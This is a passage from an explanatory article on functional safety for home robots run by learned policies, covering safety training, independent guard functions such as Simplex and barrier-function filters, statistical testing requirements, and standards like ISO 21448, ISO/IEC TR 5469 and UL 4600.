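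Interpreting an accident in a home requires similar care. If a robot drops a knife, the policy may have opened the gripper, or a motor may have failed. The accident is evidence about the policy's choices only if the robot's records show that the policy commanded the release and that the parts were working.

The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A manufacturer that builds a home robot around the model therefore can't name it as the safety function that keeps a hot pan off a towel.

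### Training for safer actions

Imitation training has no term for harm, but developers can add one afterwards. SafeVLA, an early method of this kind, uses reinforcement learning with a limit on safety violations. In general form, such training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $R$ is the reward for doing the task, $C$ is the total cost of the safety violations in a run, and $d$ is the limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs.

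Limiting only the average allows rare but serious harm. Suppose bumping a cup counts as 1, hitting someone's head counts as 100, and the limit is an average of 1 per run. A policy that hits someone's head in one run out of 100 and otherwise does everything perfectly meets the limit. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also objects that this kind of training lacks an explicit way to enforce the limit once the robot is at work.

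*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid trading safety against reward. During training, a second network estimates from the camera images whether the robot is still in a safe region. The policy learns to pursue its task inside that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports a 57% lower total safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. But a 57% lower safety cost doesn't necessarily mean 57% fewer injuries, since avoiding many small bumps could lower the total as much as avoiding one serious blow.

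Fan and colleagues give a clearer comparison of one policy before and after training. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a newer relative of $\pi_0$, 1,600 times and collected 607 pairs of runs. Both runs in each pair began from the same position and completed the task, but one broke a limit and the other didn't. They then trained the policy to prefer the safer movements, repeated the training three times, and averaged the results over the same 200 test runs:

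| Share of test runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Kept every limit | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Completed the task but broke a limit | 14.5% | 8.2% |

The number of runs that broke a limit fell from 30 to about 18, and the policy completed almost as many tasks as before. This is a worthwhile improvement from a fairly small amount of data. The policy would have scored slightly worse on a benchmark that counts only completed tasks.

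The test used new starting positions but the same group of tasks and the same limits as the training, so it doesn't show whether the policy would avoid a danger that the researchers hadn't included, such as a towel on a hot ring. Even for the dangers they had included, the trained policy broke a limit in about one run out of eleven.

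## Limiting the robot with a protective function outside the policy

Since safety training doesn't prevent every dangerous action, designers usually add an independent protective function that limits or stops the robot whatever the policy commands. The policy can then stay in Class A for any hazard that this function fully covers, and the assessor has a much smaller program to examine.

The idea is older than learned policies. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump still has to be safe. It can withhold any dose that would bring the total above a safe limit, whatever the patient's reason for pressing the button.

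### Six steps for one hazard

Suppose the hazard is that the home robot drives into a toddler. The designer can proceed as follows:

1. Name the hazard. "The robot hits a child while driving" is specific enough to work with, but "unsafe driving" isn't.
2. Choose quantities that a sensor can measure. Here they are the clear distance ahead and the robot's speed.
3. Set the limit. The robot must always be able to stop within the clear distance.
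4. Assign the class. If nothing else would stop the robot, Class C is the safer choice, as it is for the arm's force limit.
5. Separate the function from the policy. The guard needs its own sensors and its own way to brake, as well as partitioning if it shares a chip with other software.
6. Test it by commanding the worst action. An engineer replaces the policy with a short program that drives the robot at full speed towards a child-sized dummy.

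The last step doesn't involve the policy, so the result stays valid when the developers retrain the policy. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) count this among the main advantages of such designs.

The engineer should also make the robot swerve towards the dummy at the last moment, speed up just before the limit, and carry its heaviest load across a wet floor, since one of these may be worse than driving straight at the dummy. The list is manageable because the guard takes only a distance and a speed as input, whereas the policy takes whole images.

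### The stopping distance

A robot moving at speed $v$ keeps that speed during the reaction time $t$, and then brakes with deceleration $a$. It travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 0.8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, this gives

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24 \text{ metres}$$

Each row of the table changes one thing about this robot:

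| Change | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 m | 0.16 m | 0.24 m |
| The sensor's readings arrive 0.1 s later | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 0.32 m |
| The sensor freezes, and a self-test finds this 0.5 s later | 0.48 m | 0.16 m | 0.64 m |
| A wet floor halves the deceleration | 0.08 m | 0.32 m | 0.40 m |
| The robot drives at half the speed | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 0.08 m |

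In the third row, the worst case, the distance sensor freezes just before a child steps in front of the robot. If the guard relied on a self-test that takes 1.28 seconds, like the full cycle of memory tests described earlier, the robot would travel about 1.26 metres in all. Comparing two distance sensors at every reading would find the fault much sooner.

The child may also be moving. The robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop (0.1 to react and 0.4 to brake), and a toddler running towards it at 1 metre per second covers half a metre in that time. The guard then has to react when they are 0.74 metres apart.

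Solving the formula for $v$ gives the highest speed from which the robot can stop within a clear distance $d$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

With 10 centimetres clear, this is about 0.46 metres per second, so the robot can still approach a table if it slows down first.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture backs up a complex controller, which cannot be fully verified, with a simple, verifiable one. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha. A decision module normally passes on the complex controller's commands, but switches to the simple controller when those commands become too risky. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

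In the home robot, the policy is the complex controller. The simple one could do nothing but brake in a straight line.

The decision module can't wait until the robot is about to touch something. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The module therefore works with a smaller set of recoverable states, $R$, from which the simple controller can always keep the robot safe. If $F(x_t, u_t)$ is the state that the robot would reach by carrying out command $u_t$ for one more cycle, the module passes the command on only if

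$$F(x_t, u_t) \in R$$

For the driving robot, $R$ contains every combination of distance and speed that satisfies

$$d \geq vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the guard checks this every 0.05 seconds, and the robot is 30 centimetres from a wall, moving towards it at 0.8 metres per second. One more cycle at that speed would leave the robot 26 centimetres from the wall, which is more than the 24 it needs to stop, so the guard lets the command through. At 26 centimetres, another cycle would leave only 22, so the guard brakes, and the robot stops 2 centimetres from the wall.

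This check doesn't show whether going to the wall was sensible. Sha explains that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but that carrying it out is safe if the resulting state is still recoverable. The method therefore suits a learned policy, whose correct commands nobody can list in advance.

Calculating the boundary of $R$ is the hardest part of the method when the task is more complicated than driving at a wall. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which applies the method to neural controllers, lists three ways to decide when to switch. The designer can shrink $R$ by the furthest the robot could move in one cycle, simulate one cycle, or compute every state the robot might reach in one cycle. The third way is useful when the floor may be wet, because the guard can allow for the weakest braking.

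The simple controller also determines how large $R$ can be. A robot whose backup can only brake has to stop further from a chair than one whose backup can also steer around it. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs combine several backup controllers so that they can intervene later. But each added controller makes the protective software larger, and the method depends on that software being simple enough to verify.

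The designer also has to decide when the policy gets control back. If the policy regains control as soon as the robot is recoverable again, the robot may repeatedly jerk forwards and brake in front of the wall. Hobbs and colleagues call the alternative a latched design, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person pressing a button.

Aircraft already use this approach, and the unverified controller can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

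The guarantee holds only if the protective part works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the decision module and the simple controller must both execute correctly in every cycle. The self-tests and structures for Classes B and C provide evidence of correct execution, so they are far more valuable on the protective part than on the policy's processor.

### Filtering commands instead of switching

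A filter can correct a dangerous command without taking over completely. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in detail. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then accepts only commands for which

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

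Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls to zero at the boundary. If the state leaves the safe set, for example because of a measurement error, $h$ is negative and the condition requires it to rise.

Suppose the gripper has to stay at least 5 centimetres from someone's face. If $D$ is their distance in metres, the designer can use $h = D - 0.05$ and $\alpha(h) = 2h$. When the gripper approaches at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes

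$$v \leq 2(D - 0.05)$$

The gripper may approach at 0.8 metres per second from 45 centimetres away and at 0.2 metres per second from 15 centimetres, but it may not approach at all from 5 centimetres.

Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's:

$$u_t = \arg\min_u \lVert u - \pi_\theta(o_t, g) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x_t, u) \geq -\alpha(h(x_t))$$

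If the arm is 15 centimetres from a person's face and the policy commands 0.6 metres per second towards the face and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the face to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm can often go around the person and finish its task, whereas switching to the brake would stop it.

This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. For a heavy robot, $h$ also has to include the braking distance, or the filter will permit commands after which the robot can't stop in time. If a filter has several conditions, there may be no command that satisfies all of them, for instance when people stand close on both sides of a moving arm. The filter then needs a backup such as the brake.

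### Filters tested on learned policies

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) put a filter of this kind between $\pi_{0.5}$ and a simulated arm. At the start of each run, a vision-language model named an object that the arm should avoid, a detector found it, and depth images gave its size and position. A tracker then followed the object while the filter kept the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it.

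The object stood still or moved at 5 centimetres per second. A run counted as a collision if anything other than its planned movement shifted the object by more than about a millimetre. The figures are averages over six patterns of movement, with 624 runs each:

| Share of runs | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Collision in which the robot touched the object | 53.9% | 13.2% |
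| Completed the task | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Completed the task without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

A real SO-101 arm touched the object in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. The arm completed 13 tasks without the filter and 11 with it, but there were too few runs to show whether the filter made the arm less useful.

Better cameras alone would not remove most of the remaining collisions. When the object moved 30 centimetres away and then stopped, the policy collided in 46.0% of runs without the filter and 22.4% with it. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion reduced the rate only to 18.4%. The filter also approximates how each part of the arm moves and doesn't account for the object's movement between updates.

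The collision rate stayed between about 23% and 25% when the tracker updated the position at least once a second, but rose to 28% when it updated every two seconds. A person's hand moves much faster than 5 centimetres per second, so a home robot would need more frequent updates.

Agarwal's filter isn't ready to serve as a Class C guard. Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee. When the filter finds no safe command, it carries out the policy's original one, although this is when the robot most needs to brake. The filter also runs on the same laptop processor as the policy. A manufacturer would have to move the filter to separate hardware or show that the policy can't interfere with its memory or timing.

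*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it holds. A filter that covers only the arm may keep the elbow away from a toddler's head but let the pan of soup hit it. On SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the policy also completed more tasks. About one run in eleven still had a collision. The method's mathematical guarantee applies only if the robot's cameras never make an obstacle look smaller than it is.

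### Hazards that depend on what things are

All of these filters keep the robot from touching something, but a pan has to touch the hob, with or without a towel on it. Before relying on a guard, the designer should therefore check whether each hazard has a quantity that a sensor can measure:

| Hazard | Useful measurement | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into someone | Distance and speed | The robot can always stop in time |
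| Crushing a hand | Force | A maximum force |
| Touching someone with a hot pan | Temperature and distance | A wider gap around hot objects |
| Reaching into a cot | Joint positions and the robot's location | A forbidden area |
| Covering a heater | Temperature, if the heater is already on | Only a partial one |
| Mixing bleach with an acidic descaler | None that identifies the bottles | None |
| Handing a child a knife | None that identifies the knife and the child | None |

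Limits on speed, force and temperature would not stop the robot from pouring bleach into descaler and filling the bathroom with chlorine. A gas sensor would detect the chlorine only after the robot had released it. A heat camera can keep the robot from hanging a coat over a heater that is on, but not over one that a timer will switch on an hour later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) has a similar example, in which an AI assistant has to tell someone to use a microwave-safe bowl. An unsafe bowl may have the same size, weight and temperature as a safe one.

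Sometimes the designer can replace such a hazard with a measurable one. If the owner keeps all the cleaning products under the sink, a reach limit can keep the arm out of that cupboard, and the guard does not have to recognise bleach. The limit does not help if someone leaves a bottle on the worktop.

A guard that has to recognise knives, children or bleach needs a detector, which is usually a trained network. The assessor then has the same problem as with the policy, because self-tests can't show that an object the detector labels a spoon is one. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs, the model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object, and the average results did not reveal the mistake.

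*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested safety filters that are given their rule in words. The filters reduced collisions, but those that worked from camera images still had high collision rates on two tasks and completed fewer tasks than filters that received the true state of the scene.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the object the robot is about to pick up from the policy's own attention, which shows the parts of the image that most influence the policy's output. It then removes that object from the list of obstacles. This avoids the need for a separate detector, but if the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object because it relies on the same attention.

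A detector is still easier to assess than a policy. People can agree on whether a picture shows a knife in the gripper, so testers can label thousands of pictures and count the detector's mistakes. They can also set the detector to stop the robot whenever its confidence is low. However, a detector that checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 will stop the robot needlessly 3.6 times an hour on average.

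### When stopping is dangerous

So far, the guard has been able to make the robot safe by stopping it, but a sudden stop can spill hot soup. While the robot brakes, the soup's surface tilts so that its slope is $a/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. In a pan 24 centimetres wide, braking at 2 metres per second squared raises the soup at the front edge by

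$$12 \times \frac{2}{9.8} \approx 2.4 \text{ centimetres}$$

and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared reduces this to 0.6 centimetres, but the stopping distance at 0.8 metres per second grows from 24 centimetres to 72. To stop gently within the original 24 centimetres, the robot must drive no faster than about 0.44 metres per second.

A guard could enforce this lower speed, but it would have to do so whenever the robot carries anything, because a weight sensor can't distinguish soup from potatoes.

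A harder conflict arises when the arm is pressing someone's hand against the worktop. Applying the brake keeps the hand trapped, while releasing the brake may free the hand but drop the pan. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same kind of conflict in aircraft that must avoid both the ground and a forbidden area. One solution is a single backup controller that accounts for both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For the arm, the guard might move the gripper back a few centimetres the way it came, keeping the pan level, before braking.

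Some machines have no safe way to stop. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't halt in the air, so its backup controller may fly it in circles. A robot that balances on two wheels or two legs falls over if the guard cuts its power, possibly onto the person the guard was protecting. Its backup controller has to keep it balanced until it can sit down or lean on something. A washing machine's guard can turn everything off if the guard itself fails, but a balancing robot's guard needs a second channel that can take over. The home robot's wide wheeled base is therefore a considerable safety advantage.

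### What tight limits cost

A designer could make almost any robot safe by limiting it to a speed and force too low to hurt anyone, but the robot would then be too weak to lift a pan. If clearing up after dinner takes 40 trips of 5 metres, lowering the robot's speed from 0.8 to 0.2 metres per second also increases its driving time from about 4 minutes to 17. Some limits rule out the job altogether. A guard that never let the robot put anything on a hot surface would protect the towel, but it would also stop the robot from putting a pan on a hot ring.

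Needless stops can also lead people to switch the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that pilots would probably switch off the F-16's system after a single false recovery. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to decide how late the system should act. A robot maker could run a similar trial by asking people to press a button when an approaching arm makes them uncomfortable.

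The F-16's priorities don't transfer directly to a home robot. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft with a lift, where failing to detect someone between the closing doors is much worse than a false alarm, because people can usually take the stairs. A home robot is more like the lift, because someone can carry the plates to the sink if the guard stops the robot unnecessarily. The designer can therefore accept more false alarms, as long as the robot stops without spilling the soup.

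## Gathering evidence about the policy's own choices

When a guard has nothing useful to measure, as with the bleach and the descaler, the household depends on the learned policy to choose well, and the manufacturer needs evidence that it does. The most direct way to get that evidence is to run the robot for a long time and count its dangerous actions.

### How many hours a test needs

If a policy takes dangerous actions at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it takes none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. That chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. So after $n$ hours without a dangerous action, the developer can say with 95% confidence that

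$$\lambda < \frac{3}{n}$$

To show a rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is the upper limit for PL d and SIL 2, the developer needs 3 million hours. A thousand robots that each work eight hours a day would take

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 8} = 375 \text{ days}$$

Small changes in the result or the standard of proof make the test longer:

| Result of the test | Hours needed | Days with 1,000 robots |
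|---|---|---|
| No dangerous action | 3.0 million | 375 |
| No dangerous action, 99% confidence | 4.6 million | 576 |
| One dangerous action | 4.7 million | 593 |
| None seen, but reviewers notice only half of them | 6.0 million | 750 |

The last row matters because reviewers can easily overlook a dangerous action in a run that completes its task.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli apply the same reasoning to systems such as flight controls. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running around the clock would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that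 it is reliable enough.

The robot's target is easier to test. Butler and Finelli call failure rates between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ per hour "moderate" and conclude that quantifying lower rates is infeasible. Testing 1,000 robots for a year is expensive but possible.

Correcting each error as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long to establish the reliability of a flight control. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the reliability required of a flight control would take 23 corrections, and finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a policy after each dangerous action is a similar process, but retraining can also spoil something that used to work, so the improvement may not continue.

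### What the hours assume

The calculation assumes that the test resembles ordinary use. A thousand robots can work for 3 million hours in only 1,000 kitchens. If the policy behaves well in all of them, the same rule applied to kitchens allows for up to 3 homes in 1,000 to have some feature that makes the robot dangerous. Among a million buyers, that would be up to 3,000 homes, and the robot might repeat its mistake every day in each of them.

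It also assumes that the policy doesn't change. If the developer releases a retrained policy every 30 days, each version accumulates only 240,000 hours on 1,000 robots. The best possible bound is then $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, more than twelve times the target. The developer can't carry over hours from the previous version, because retraining may change any of the policy's behavior.

A developer can replay the old recordings and check what the new policy would have commanded. This takes little effort and will expose some mistakes. However, once the new policy would have moved the arm differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the camera would have recorded under that policy.

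### Testing one hazard at a time

The developer can save most of those hours if the hazard has a name. Say a study of ordinary homes finds that the robot is about to put down a pan on a hot ring with a towel on it once in every 5,000 hours of work. If the policy gets this wrong with probability $p$, the rate of towel fires is at most $p/5{,}000$ per hour. For $10^{-6}$ per hour, $p$ has to be below 1 in 200, and the same rule of three gives

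$$\frac{3}{1/200} = 600 \text{ trials}$$

without a mistake. At five minutes each, 600 trials take 50 hours instead of 3 million.

The towels, hobs and lighting in those trials have to vary as they do in real homes, and any error in the earlier figure of 5,000 hours produces a proportional error in the result. The towel hazard also has to share the $10^{-6}$ allowance with other hazards. If a hundred hazards share it equally, this one gets $10^{-8}$ and needs 60,000 trials. Those trials would still take only 5,000 hours of work, so staged trials are an efficient way to test any hazard that someone has thought of, but they provide almost no evidence about the others.

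### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers met this problem earlier, when cars began to brake for things that their cameras had misread. ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and covers danger from a function that has no fault in the usual sense but was badly specified or can't perform well enough. ISO accepts that these shortcomings could be called systematic faults, but says they need different measures because the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO names machine learning as a case where the problem is relevant.

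The standard sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pan on a clear ring | A pan on a towel on a hot ring |
| Unknown | Harmless clutter that nobody has listed | Whatever nobody has thought of |

The manufacturer looks for weaknesses in the design and for "triggering conditions" that expose them, changes the design, and tests it in the known scenarios. It must then evaluate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios and keep watching for problems after the product goes on sale.

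In the robot's case, the towel on the hot ring is the triggering condition. The camera may be unable to detect that the ring is hot, which is a performance insufficiency, and the demonstrations may include no towels, which resembles an insufficiency of specification. The manufacturer could add a heat camera, forbid the robot to use the hob, or make it ask a person first. ISO 21448 generally excludes fire hazards unless the intended function causes them directly, so its reasoning would extend to a towel fire.

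The standard calls for a validation target for unknown scenarios. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. Setting Y with the $3/n$ rule again gives 3 million hours.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to divide a whole vehicle's risk target among its components. A robot maker would face the same problem. If the robot is allowed one towel fire in 100 million hours, someone has to decide how often the camera may miss a towel and how often the policy may ignore one that the camera has shown clearly.

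ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles in series production, so a robot maker can borrow its method but can't claim to be within its scope. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025, and the new edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO also has a committee draft, *Earth moving machinery*, that adapts the method to that industry.

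### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is less tied to one industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts it without changes. The report's example classification begins with what the AI is for:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the home robot |
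|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions | A trained detector that stops the arm above a towel |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, but makes no decisions for it | A network that reports a dirty lens on the heat camera |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety function | A tool that writes the guard's code or suggests test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A policy that changes how often the guard must act |
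| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A voice assistant on a separate, isolated chip |

When a heat camera covers the towel, the policy fits Level C better than Level D. The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and a policy that keeps lowering pans onto towels raises that demand. Without a heat camera, the policy has to prevent the fire itself, which is closest to Level A1.

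The classification also depends on how well existing methods can deal with the technology. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. In Class III, developers can't identify such methods. The report puts the ordinary program libraries that run a network in Class I and says the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

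According to the report, no suitable set of methods was known for Class III at Levels A1 to C when it was published. The manufacturer's wording of the task therefore matters a great deal. "Don't lower a pan onto cloth" arguably allows Class II, because people can label pictures of cloth and stage trials. "Tidy the kitchen and hurt no one" looks like Class III. The report also allows learning during use only at Level D, which rules out a fire-prevention policy that retrains itself each night on the owner's corrections.

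Much of the report's advice on testing concerns simulation. A thousand simulated kitchens run at ten times normal speed would complete 3 million hours in 12.5 days, but the resulting bound would apply only to simulated kitchens. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore calls for validating the simulator, partly by comparing it with physical tests. For the towel, that means checking how the simulator draws crumpled cloth and whether a hot ring looks hot in the simulated image only when it would in a real kitchen.

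TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and examples but sets no requirements. Part 1 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain examples, but it was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. A manufacturer should check the stage of each part before promising a customer that the robot will comply with it.

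### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a written argument that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, with evidence for each step. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600) requires one for autonomous products. The first edition (2020) uses cars as its worked example but describes a general framework, and says many of its prompts will apply to other kinds of autonomous system.

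Part of a safety case for the claim "the robot will not start a fire by putting a pan on cloth" might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot meets a towel on a hot ring at most once in 5,000 hours | A study of ordinary homes | Volunteers who tidy up because they are in a study |
| The policy avoids the towel | 60,000 staged trials | Black cloth on a black glass hob |
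| The robot in the shop has the same policy | A hash of the weights | An update |
| The manufacturer will learn of new dangers | Reports from owners | Near misses that nobody notices |

The last column is important because the manufacturer has to fill it by searching for reasons why its own argument might fail, and a reviewer can add a row. In a Class B assessment, the laboratory looks for the faults listed in a table. The manufacturer's search suits the towel case much better than a memory test does, but it also lets a careless manufacturer write a persuasive document around a weak trial.

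UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. Design teams are expected to add to its lists of prompts.

Even an honest expert leaves some doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that a claim about safety is rarely certain and that expert judgment will probably remain part of such arguments. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the policy makes the mistake in fewer than 1 of 1,000 towel scenes. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of doubt hides a policy that always makes it. The chance of a mistake in the next scene could then be as high as

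$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

or eleven times the figure in the claim. At that point it is more useful to reduce the doubt than to improve the policy.

The third edition of UL 4600, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added lorries and still covers other products that work without human supervision. A home robot could reasonably count as one. The standard is voluntary, and CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an April meeting of the UL 4600 committee, which agency staff planned to join, as a voluntary standards meeting. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated cars and uses UL 4600 to help fill the gap.

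### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

If tests can't cover every kitchen, a monitor might detect when the robot is in one that differs from its training and have it stop or ask for help. TR 5469 describes such monitors, with caveats. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. Neural networks that classify images also often give wrong answers with high confidence.

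When dangerous scenes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, then 10,000 scenes produce an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is real. An owner who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next one too.

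Reducing dangerous actions by up to 90% would still be well worthwhile, but the reduction would be hard to prove. Testers would need a fair sample of dangerous scenes that nobody anticipated, and they can only stage scenes that someone has thought of. The Diff-DAgger experiments described earlier don't settle this, because they tested how well a detector predicted task failure rather than harm.

The towel may also be too familiar to set off a detector, which is more useful for detecting a fogged lens or a loose camera.

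### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range instead of testing examples. Imagine a tiny network whose only output is the arm's speed towards a person,

$$v = \max(0,\ 2D - 0.1)$$

where $D$ is the distance in metres. For every distance from 0 to 5 centimetres, $2D - 0.1$ lies between −0.1 and 0, so the speed is zero. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many distances, which no number of tests could do.

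Each $\max$ has two cases, though, so a larger network with 50 of them can have up to $2^{50}$ combinations. Checking them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating a range of possible values for each layer, but these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. Verification has mainly worked on networks much smaller than a policy like OpenVLA.

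Even with a faster computer, a harder problem would remain. To prove that the policy never puts a pan on a towel, someone has to define, in pixels, every image that contains a towel on a hot ring. People can define only a small neighbourhood of one photograph, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1% in brightness. A proof for that neighbourhood shows that slight noise won't change the policy's command, but it doesn't cover the same towel folded in half.

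Formal verification is therefore more promising for the guard. If the guard includes a small network that takes only distance and speed, an engineer can state which outputs are safe for every input and may be able to prove that the network produces only those.

### Whether the evidence can be enough

There is a reasonable case that evidence of this kind can support a safety claim. ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software's reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Where it is possible, he adds, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability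 and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

One argument against relying on testing for appliances is the number sold. If a million robots each worked eight hours a day at a rate of $10^{-6}$ dangerous actions per hour, they would take eight dangerous actions a day. To keep the whole fleet below one a year, the rate would have to be about $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is far lower than Butler and Finelli think testing can establish. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

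A few thousand staged trials can justify saying that a policy seldom puts pans on towels, and an assessor should give that evidence weight. But they don't show that a million robots will almost never hurt anyone in a way nobody foresaw. The sceptics have the better argument on that claim today, because neither unfamiliar-scene detectors nor formal proofs can yet replace the missing hours of testing.

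A manufacturer could collect those hours by expanding slowly. If 100 robots work for a year without a dangerous action, the $3/n$ rule still allows an average of up to about 30 dangerous actions the next year in a fleet of 1,000 robots, but only about 6 in a fleet of 200. However, a fleet that doubles every year takes more than thirteen years to grow from 100 robots to a million. The calculation also holds only if the policy never changes in that time.
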